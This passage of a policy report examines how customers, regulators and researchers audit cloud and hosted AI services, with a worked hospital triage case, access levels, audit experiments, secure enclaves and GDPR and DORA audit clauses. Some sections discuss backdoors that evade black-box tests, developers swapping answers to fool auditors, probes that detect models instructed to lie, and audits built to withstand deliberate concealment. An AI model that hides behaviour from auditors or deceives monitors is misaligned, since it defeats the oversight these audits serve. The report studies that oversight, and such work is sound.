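# Third-Party Audit Access and Reporting Duties for Privately Operated Cloud and Hosted AI Services

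## What are cloud and hosted AI services, and who inspects them?

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power over a network. Instead of buying servers, a customer pays a compute provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, to use the processors, storage and networks in the provider's data centres. A hosted AI service gives customers access to an AI model in the same way. The model runs on machines that its developer or a cloud firm controls, and customers send it text or other data and get an output back without ever holding the model itself.

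Banks, hospitals and governments depend on cloud and hosted AI services, and private firms hold most of the evidence of how these services work. Third-party audit access allows an outsider (a customer, a regulator, a public auditor, a researcher) to examine that evidence. Reporting duties require the firms to disclose some of it themselves.

The industry sorts cloud services by how much the provider runs for the customer, and a customer can check less alone as the provider runs more. Under infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare machines and installs everything else. Under platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and the tools, which may include an AI model for the customer to build on. Software as a service is a finished application that the customer logs in to.

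### The chain behind one answer

Few AI products come from a single firm. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which chip makers supply compute providers, compute providers supply model developers, and developers supply the firms that build applications for businesses and consumers. It draws on public documents about 36 large model developers from November 2022 to October 2026 and, after filtering, identifies 4,520 organisations with about 37,000 links between them. Some links are indirect. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accesses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. Many firms also have several roles, such as cloud providers that train their own models and sell applications. The map is incomplete because public documents omit private deals, and its coverage is weakest for organisations far from the large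 developers, including hospitals and their suppliers.

Suppose a public hospital buys a triage assistant, a program that suggests how urgently a patient needs care. The vendor has not trained a model itself. Its program adds its own instructions to the nurse's notes and sends both to a developer's hosted model, which runs in the data centres of a third firm, a compute provider. One evening a nurse enters the symptoms of a patient with diabetes, and the assistant suggests an appointment within two days. The patient goes home and comes back the next morning by ambulance. The hospital, the vendor, the developer and the compute provider each hold a different part of the evidence about that advice.

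| Link in the chain | Evidence it holds | What the hospital normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Logs of entry to its buildings and systems, maintenance records, billing and hardware-use data | An outside auditor's report on its controls |
| Model developer | Model weights (the learned numbers that fix the model's behaviour), training records, test results, version history, any prompts and outputs it retains | Published documentation |
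| Application vendor | The instructions around each query, its code and settings, complaints from other hospitals, its contract with the developer | Whatever the purchase contract obliges it to show |
| Hospital | The purchase contract, staff log-ins, notes entered and advice displayed, patient records | All of it |
| Patient | A discharge letter and a memory of the evening | The patient's account, if there is a complaint |

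The compute provider owns the machines but knows little about the advice. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) found in *Governing Through the Cloud* that such firms have at least their customers' billing information and basic technical data on hardware use. A provider could probably use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job used. It would need direct access to the customer's code and data to tell what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

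### What the hospital can find out

The hospital can learn much from its own files, if it has kept them, including who was logged in, what the nurse typed, what advice appeared on the screen and whether anyone questioned it. It also knows what happened to the patient, which nobody further up the supply chain does. It could compare a year of advice with later diagnoses to work out how often the assistant advises sending emergency patients home.

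The hospital cannot discover why, because it does not know which version of the model produced the output, what instructions the vendor had given the model that evening, whether the developer ever tested it on triage, or whether other hospitals have complained of the same thing. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see. Firms generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but little beyond that. Developers face the same limit, and one that sells access to a general-purpose model may not know that a hospital uses it for triage. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the model was made and where it is used, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no participant knows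 enough about both.

Secrecy is only one reason a regulated user may be unaware of risks that suppliers have built in. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way their technologies interact, and appear only once the system is in use. This last kind of risk is difficult for auditors. For example, if the vendor had told the model to keep its answers short and reassuring, and the developer then released an update that followed such instructions more closely, neither firm's files would record a fault.

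Employers who buy hiring software have the same problem. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), employers who find a discriminatory pattern cannot tell whether the vendor's component or their own configuration produced it, and switching vendors is expensive. The paper proposes that auditors identify who controls each component, then test the components separately and together. For the hospital, this means someone must map the supply chain before anyone can audit it.

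### Why a site visit tells less than in a factory

An inspector in a data centre can see the servers and check the locks, cameras, generators and fire suppression. This equipment matters because a theft or a power cut would harm the hospital, but nothing in the building shows how the model responds to a patient with diabetes. In a factory, by contrast, an inspector can see the product, the machinery and the people who run it in one place.

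Most customers will not get to inspect a data centre in person. AWS refuses to give them tours and offers independent auditors' reports instead. AWS says that each site hosts many customers, and that a visit would give a stranger physical access that exposes them all. It also keeps the locations confidential. Outsiders can enter only if an approved AWS employee applies on their behalf.

Even a thorough visit would cover only the provider's share of the work, because cloud firms divide security duties with their customers under "shared responsibility". AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the company responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning buildings, hardware, networks and the software that runs the machines, and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine must patch its operating system and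 set its firewall, while one who rents only storage leaves the operating system to AWS but still manages data, encryption options and permissions. If the triage vendor sets those permissions wrongly and exposes patient files to the internet, an inspector could still find nothing wrong at the data centre. A visit would reveal physical security well, but customers inherit that entirely from the provider and have to take an auditor's word for it.

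AI adds more layers of responsibility to divide. Microsoft distinguishes the AI platform (the model and the infrastructure under it), the application built on it, and people's use of that application. For a finished product such as its Copilot assistant, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the whole application stack. Where customers build on its platform, it shares responsibility with them for model design, tuning and integration. These are the providers' own schemes, and they describe a provider and its customer, but the hospital's chain has four organisations, and the hospital may have a contract with only one of the other three.

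A hosted model can also change overnight without any visible sign at the hospital. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers update their models regularly, reserve the right to alter or withdraw services at will, and leave customers with few ways to reassess them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. It calls for auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and for the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer apply.

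Evidence that would help an auditor may also be confidential or mixed with confidential material. A developer's model weights are among its most valuable trade secrets, and the prompt logs that could show whether the assistant failed elsewhere contain other hospitals' patient data. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers use service contracts and technical interfaces to keep control while avoiding accountability. Both explanations can apply when a provider refuses access, and a customer has no good way to tell which does.

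### Audit, evaluation, attestation, inspection, report

People use these words loosely, and a company that describes its product as "independently tested" may mean any of several things.

An audit is an independent check of a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard, using evidence the auditor is entitled to see. Brundage and colleagues stress that it is systematic and covers an organisation's activities, records and technologies. An audit of the triage vendor might compare its complaint files and release records with a medical-software standard. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal to audit at three levels: the organisation's governance, the model and the application. The proposal would also treat records of who approved a deployment, and which risks they waived, as evidence in their own right. The hospital's purchasing committee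 would also have such records.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance by giving it a hundred invented patient cases. It may form part of an audit, but it does not examine the company's conduct. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include measurements of organisations.) How much an evaluator learns depends on their level of access, which ranges from the model's answers alone to its full internals.

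An accountant or certifier examines a provider's controls and writes an attestation report, which thousands of customers can read instead of each visiting the provider. SOC 2 is the best-known kind, and AWS shares its SOC 2 report only with readers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The hospital can learn from such a report whether the cloud firm controls entry to its buildings, but not whether the assistant recognises an emergency.

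In a regulatory inspection, officials examine a company under a power given to them by statute, and they can usually order changes or impose penalties. A reporting duty is a legal or contractual obligation for a company to send specified facts to someone, such as notice of an outage. Heim and colleagues rightly separate reporting from record keeping, since a provider can keep records without having to send them to anyone.

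### Who does the checking, and by what right

The hospital could hire an auditor, who would answer to the hospital but see only what its contracts allow. The vendor, the developer or the compute provider could each hire one too. That auditor would probably see far more, but would be paid by the company being audited. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for mandatory disclosure of financial ties and for terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A regulator's examiner enforces particular rules on particular firms. A state audit office, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States or the National Audit Office in the United Kingdom, examines public spending and would start with the hospital's decision to buy.

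The last kind of inspector is an outside researcher who uses the product without invitation, as any member of the public can. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions that reached millions of users. The following month researchers published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes as the first independent safety evaluation of the service. Clinicians wrote 60 patient cases, and the researchers put each one to the service under 16 sets of conditions, collecting 960 responses. The service recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but overall it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to an assessment within 24 to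 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted when family or friends played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care.

Newer models have done better on a different test, but the questions and products differ too much for the two studies to measure progress. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three general chatbots on respiratory questions and found that ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Both studies show that outsiders without special access can find dangerous failures, but outsiders need evidence that is not public to find the cause or check what the company knew before launch.

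There are four ways to obtain such evidence. A customer can secure a right to inspect in its purchase contract. A regulator can use statutory powers to demand records or enter premises, whether or not the company agrees. A law can require the company to commission an audit or disclose the facts itself. A company can also voluntarily let an outsider inspect it.

The hospital's obvious starting point, at least in the United States, is its contract. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires a cloud provider that handles patient data for a hospital to sign an agreement to protect the data, and holds the provider directly liable for failing to safeguard electronic records. But HHS, the federal health department, says the HIPAA rules do not expressly require the provider to document its security practices for customers or let them audit it. Customers may ask for either in the contract. A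 large hospital group might get it, but Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, at least to smaller clients. An audit right against the vendor reaches the developer and the cloud firm only if the vendor has imposed matching duties on them through a contract term called a flow-down clause.

Auditors can see more of a developer's internal information with its consent, but the developer sets the terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues also hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. If the triage assistant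 runs on such a model, the hospital could examine all of its vendor's code and still have to rely on the developer's claims about the model that produced the advice.

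## How much access does an auditor need?

To check a developer's claims about its model, an auditor needs some form of access from the developer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. With black-box access, the auditor can put questions to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, or some of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights, and lets the auditor retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results, and an auditor can have it with or without access to the model itself.

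For the triage assistant, each kind of access would settle a different question.

| Access | An auditor can establish | An auditor cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | That the assistant sends a particular emergency home | That no other wording would trigger a hidden fault |
| Grey-box | How close the model came to giving different advice | Whether retraining would bring back a dangerous ability |
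| White-box | Whether retraining would bring back a dangerous ability | What data the developer trained the model on |
| Outside-the-box | Whether the developer's own tests found the fault before launch | How the model answers a case that nobody has tried |

### The dispute over black-box testing

Casper and colleagues argued that audits based on black-box access miss too much. At the time, publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on such access. Auditors can try only a small fraction of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and unusual attacks. They also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

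Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires white-box and outside-the-box access.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. It works on any kind of model, exposes less of the company's property, and provides evidence about the actual system. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum may not be enough. Cen and Alur also claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor tests the same system that the public uses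 and the developer passes on its real answers. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can alter the system's behaviour without touching the model that the auditor tested, by changing a filter, a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) or a routing rule.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

Neither side had measured how much more an auditor learns from each extra degree of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (November 2026) measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, while also varying the number of queries an auditor can make and the auditor's computing capacity.

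A probe took the place of the human auditor. It was a small neural network that learned to do one audit task from whatever information the auditor would have. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added a raw score or word probabilities. Each further level added another hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the model's calculation), working back from the output towards the input. The number of parameters in the probe, the values it adjusts as it learns, represented computing capacity.

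The researchers trained a probe for each combination of access *ℓ*, queries *n* and probe size *p*, and tested it on cases it had not seen. They repeated this 64 times per combination with different random draws, then drew level curves joining combinations with the same score. If a curve includes both high access with few queries and low access with many queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

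The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) given group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) given group 0] |

For the hospital, this gap might be the difference between how often the assistant recommends urgent care for men and for women. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding or penalising the gap by different amounts so that its size varied widely. The gap runs from 0 to 1, and a larger probe cut the average error in estimating it by 0.02 to 0.10. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, which a black-box auditor already has.

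In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different case, chosen to reverse the prediction while looking plausible. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and measured how well a probe separated honest responses from swapped ones, using a score (AUROC) on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only the prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05, so the average with all of these available was only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

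The third task used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to detect the lies without being given the instructions. Access to one hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 example transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. With all 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

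So extra queries can sometimes replace deeper access to a model. If a company refuses to open its model but offers more queries, an auditor checking for fairness would lose little by accepting. For lies, extra queries nearly made up for the missing access on average, and fully did so for Mistral. For swapped answers, no number of queries made up for seeing only the prediction. An auditor who suspects the company of cheating should therefore be the least willing to settle for black-box access.

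Deeper access also helped less with kinds of lie that were missing from the probe's training. On these, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. On one kind, it did no better than chance for two of the models. Extra transcripts slightly lowered the scores on unfamiliar lies, plausibly because the probe had adapted too closely to the familiar ones.

The audits were simulated, and the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each. The scores are lower bounds on what the same resources could achieve, because a better-designed probe might score higher. However, the level curves use the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which somewhat overstates the probes' performance. The experiments also went no deeper than hidden layers, so they did not test what auditors gain from retraining a model or reading its training data, two of the main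 advantages that Casper and colleagues claimed for deeper access. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

### Three access levels for testing a model

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (January 2026) proposed three access levels for these evaluations in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, partly to clarify what "appropriate" access means in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level specifies access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

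Access Level 1 is black-box, but it gives evaluators far more than a customer gets. They can query versions of the model saved during training and versions not trained to refuse harmful requests, read the model's written reasoning, and switch off its filters. They also receive the system prompt, an outline of the training data and details of the safeguards. They have at least 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to reveal obvious weaknesses and suggest it for minor updates or low-risk models.

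Access Level 2 adds word probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, retraining on the evaluator's own examples, and details of how the company ran its own tests. Word probabilities make estimates more precise. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a dangerous answer, an evaluator may need hundreds of attempts to measure that from answers alone. Retraining shows whether a model can do a task it refuses to do. This level suits a model with a significant jump in capability, and Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could provide it now.

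Access Level 3 lets auditors inspect activations, gradients (which show how small changes would affect the result) and filters. It also gives them a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports. This level should give the most accurate results. But when Charnock and colleagues wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, so the evidence for its value came from models with public weights.

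Charnock and colleagues say that the aspects of access do not appear to be substitutes. This seems to contradict the later experiments, but the two papers compare different things. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, which is very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who has the whole training set. They also accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline. Both papers support deciding what the audit must find before negotiating access.

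### Four assurance levels for auditing a company

An evaluator with Access Level 3 to a model could still be wrong about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A company might submit its best-behaved product while using a riskier version internally, or protect its public service but leave its stored weights exposed. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) therefore apply to audits of companies and indicate how much confidence a reader can place in the result.

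| Level | What the company opens | An example of what the auditor could conclude | What could still escape | Duration and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an interface, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | A few weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled prompting, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
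| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, past incidents, staff across departments | The company's own tests are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Years; several million dollars a year |
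| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware for testing, premises at short notice, full access for several independent teams | The company is complying even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's honesty. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that their samples are representative. Only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader who expects the company to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty.

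They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The costs, like these dates, are loose estimates, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still largely a research programme.

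The schemes define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently, so a reader can learn little about an audit from the label alone. Casper and colleagues class retraining as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class retraining on the evaluator's own examples as grey-box. AAL-1 is nominally black-box but includes access to the raw scores behind each word, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box.

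### What companies fear

Companies have reasons to refuse deep access even when they have nothing to hide. Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and without having paid the very large cost of developing it. Training data and prompt logs may contain personal information. Knowledge of how a company trains its models is valuable to rivals, and Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass it from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

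The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, convened a taskforce on these risks with Google's support. In May 2026 Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) published its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It names seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
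- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen log-in details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Several of these concerns are based on real cases. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have copied abilities from OpenAI's models through mass automated queries, a method called distillation. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about its AI data centres.

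Only the LLaMA case resembles an audit. The DeepSeek allegation involves someone using an ordinary interface, and the Google case involves an insider. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not necessarily specific to outside evaluation and that some of the threats are hypothetical. The examples show that the assets are worth stealing, but they are much weaker evidence of how often auditors leak them.

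The taskforce also rated each kind of access as high, medium or low for each risk. Permission to change a model's internals rated as the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could use it to insert a backdoor or remove safeguards. Reading internals rated high for theft and for accidental exposure. Ordinary queries were among the least dangerous, but they still rated medium for theft and high for bypassing safeguards. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They still weaken the case for refusing auditors all access, since developers already accept the risks of ordinary queries from every paying customer.

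### Letting auditors look without letting them copy

Auditors can do most white-box work without taking a copy of the model, which addresses much of the fear of theft. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and the auditor sends in the analysis to run there. They say this allows every model-testing technique that full white-box access does and prevents only copying the weights. The interface still leaks a little information. Researchers have worked out parts of a commercial model's design from the word probabilities it returned, and activations and gradients could reveal more.

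Documents and training records can stay on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest using reading rooms, escorts and temporary accounts that expire automatically, as other industries do. Brundage and colleagues borrow an idea from company mergers, the "clean team", whose members may see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would matter. They also suggest having different auditors examine different parts of the company. This limits what any one person can leak, but makes faults that arise between the parts harder to notice.

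Hurel and colleagues would add security screening of evaluators' staff, a check of the evaluator's own defences before access begins, logs of every session, and contracts that require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards. They would make developers responsible for every technical control and jointly responsible for nearly all the others. This is sensible for security, but it means the company under audit builds and runs the environment in which the auditor works.

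These measures answer the trade-secret objection fairly well. Financial auditors and prospective buyers routinely see confidential material under similar terms, and a company that gives them access has to explain why a safety auditor is different. Brundage and colleagues say that if the company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

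### Secret questions for a secret model

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in its next model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and the test then loses its value. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. The method relies on a secure enclave, a sealed environment inside a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into.

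The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the session ends. It produces a signed fingerprint of all the software it has loaded. The developer and the auditor each compare this fingerprint with the one they expect from the published source code, and send nothing unless they match. The developer then uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the questions. Code runs only if both approve it. Either party may hide parts of its own code, but the enclave restricts the hidden parts to a list of functions that cannot send data out. The auditor receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

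OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small early trial that the organisation ran in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The trial used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. According to Trask and colleagues, that model was GPT-2, released in 2019, and the test data had five rows.

In the pilots that Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026, both sides had real secrets to protect. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model. The auditing institute AVERI and the benchmark organisation MLCommons tested it on unpublished safety questions in one pilot, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in the other. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of such a system below 5%. Setting it up still took some effort, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind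 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their work on the unfamiliar infrastructure. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

An auditor who uses an enclave must still trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude. The auditor must also trust some of the chip's lowest-level software without inspecting it, because its source code is closed. In these pilots, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the auditors' protection from Google depended heavily on the chip makers. Many of the paper's authors also work at Google.

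The pilots used enclaves to protect sets of test questions, which is a black-box use. An enclave could in principle also run an auditor's analysis of a model's activations, but that would go beyond what the pilots did. An enclave cannot replace the parts of an audit that need people, such as asking a safety team why it approved a release.

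## What can a customer's contract oblige a cloud provider to open?

A contract can oblige a provider to open whatever the two sides agree on, but most customers sign the provider's standard terms. Those terms usually let a customer get a report on the provider's security and privacy controls, and sometimes an audit of those controls once a year at the customer's expense. The standard data-protection terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS give customers no right to audit an AI model. Financial firms in the EU can demand more from their suppliers because the law specifies what their contracts must contain.

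### The parts of an audit clause

Suppose the hospital with the triage assistant is negotiating an audit clause with its vendor. The clause has to specify who may inspect and what they may see. If it names only the hospital, the hospital cannot send a specialist firm, and few hospitals employ anyone who could audit a language model. A right to "records" would cover complaint files and release notes, but perhaps not the running system, the premises or interviews with the staff who approved a release.

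The terms on notice, frequency and cost determine whether the hospital can use its audit right when it needs to. Thirty days' notice is reasonable for a routine audit, but after an accident the audit could come too late if the vendor deletes its logs after two weeks. If the contract allows only one audit a year, the hospital may have already used it when an incident happens, so a careful buyer asks for an exception after incidents. If the hospital must pay the vendor's costs as well as its own auditor, it may never audit.

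Confidentiality terms may stop the hospital from warning other hospitals about a fault found in an audit, and limits on use may stop it from relying on the audit's findings in a lawsuit. The hospital also needs a flow-down clause to extend its audit rights to the developer and the compute provider. The audit clause needs a remedy for refused access. If the only remedy is to end the contract, the hospital would lose the assistant and still not get the evidence.

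### Two European laws that dictate the clause

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and remains part of UK law, requires an audit clause whenever one organisation processes personal data on another's behalf. Under Article 28(3)(h), the processor (here the vendor) must give the controller (the hospital) the information needed to demonstrate compliance with the article. It must also "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections", by the hospital or an auditor it appoints.

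This right covers the duties in Article 28, such as security and confidentiality. It would let a European hospital check who could read the nurse's notes, but not whether the advice was sound. The article sets no notice period, frequency or price, and providers set their own conditions on these points.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Every contract for a technology service must cover certain basics, such as where the provider keeps data and how it will help during an incident. Stricter terms apply if the service supports a "critical or important" function, such as a bank's payments. For these services, Article 30 in the official text on EUR-Lex requires "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the firm, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor. Inspectors may copy relevant documents on site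 if these are critical to the provider's operations, and the provider may not use other contracts or internal policies to obstruct them. (EU authorities also have direct powers over the most important providers, which do not depend on any contract.)

The firm's "unrestricted" right to audit has limits, though one questioner told EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, that the word was "very troublesome". The parties may agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an inspection would affect other clients' rights, and the firm must decide in advance, according to risk, which areas it will audit and how often. A very small firm may agree to let an independent third party inspect instead, even one that the provider appoints.

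The supplementary rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/1773 limit how far a report can replace an inspection. A financial firm must use its own internal auditors or appoint someone else to audit the provider. It may add certifications and the provider's audit reports where appropriate, but must not "over time rely solely on" them. The Council of the European Union's explanation of the rules also distinguishes the required audit from these optional methods.

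A firm that uses a provider's report must meet eight conditions. Among other things, it must confirm that the report is current and covers the systems the firm depends on, that the auditor is competent, and that the auditor tested whether key controls work in practice. The firm must also keep a contractual right to ask for a wider scope and to carry out its own audit.

DORA also strengthens a financial firm's threat to leave. The firm must be able to end a contract if the provider has evident weaknesses in managing its technology risks, or if the contract prevents supervisors from doing their job. For critical functions, it must also have a tested exit plan. The hospital has no equivalent law to rely on, and unless it has a plan for working without the assistant, its threat to terminate would not worry the vendor much.

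### What providers' standard terms grant

OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and AWS's *European Sovereign Cloud Addendum* (2025) set out different ways to meet the GDPR's audit duty. The AWS addendum applies only to a separate cloud that the company runs within the EU.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS (European Sovereign Cloud) |
|---|---|---|---|
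| Documents on request | Privacy and security policies, once a year | Outside auditors' reports, such as SOC 2 | Certificates and SOC reports |
| Customer's own audit | Once a year, to the extent that data protection law requires it | Once in 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it | Customer instructs AWS to carry out AWS's own yearly audit |
| Who chooses the auditor | Customer | Customer | AWS |
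| Who pays | Customer | Customer | AWS |
| Scope | Whether OpenAI handles personal data as the addendum requires | Relevant controls and compliance with the addendum, with details agreed jointly | Security measures, including data centres |
| Results | Confidential to OpenAI | Customer may use them only to meet regulatory audit requirements or confirm compliance | Confidential to AWS |

OpenAI may also offer a summary of its audit reports instead of an inspection, where data protection law permits. Anthropic's terms do not include this option, but the customer must also pay Anthropic's reasonable costs unless the law requires the audit or the audit follows a security breach.

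AWS grants customers the least audit access. A customer that exercises its audit right gets the audit that AWS would have commissioned anyway. The customer can ask for a different audit and may end the contract if AWS declines. The GDPR refers to an auditor "mandated by the controller", and AWS's clause fits those words only if the customer's instruction counts as the mandate.

Financial customers can get better terms from the same companies. Microsoft's *DORA contract mapping* describes a separate addendum that lets eligible financial firms terminate if they object to a material change involving an important subcontractor. Microsoft's *Financial Services DORA Addendum* (2024) also lets them end a critical service if Microsoft shows evident weakness in managing technology risk. Even so, providers steer banks towards documents. AWS, for example, tells them how to download its compliance reports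 for their oversight and internal audits.

The hospital could not use any of these audit clauses to find out why the triage assistant failed. OpenAI's covers the handling of personal data, so it excludes training records and safety tests. Anthropic's might cover slightly more, because Anthropic promises in its addendum to have procedures for testing and approving changes to technology that processes customer data. An auditor could argue that a model update is such a change. But the promise is part of a list of security measures, and Anthropic would have to agree to the audit's scope beforehand.

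Other terms limit what customers can find out for themselves. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid them to reverse engineer the service, and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids them to bypass its safety measures. A triage vendor that wanted to test how easily those measures fail would therefore need OpenAI's permission.

Anthropic's terms also make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit the customer's purpose, and cap most liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The customer must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about how it uses the service. This is reasonable because a developer has to detect misuse, but the customer gets no matching right to ask how Anthropic tested the model for medical advice.

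### How a right fails at the next supplier

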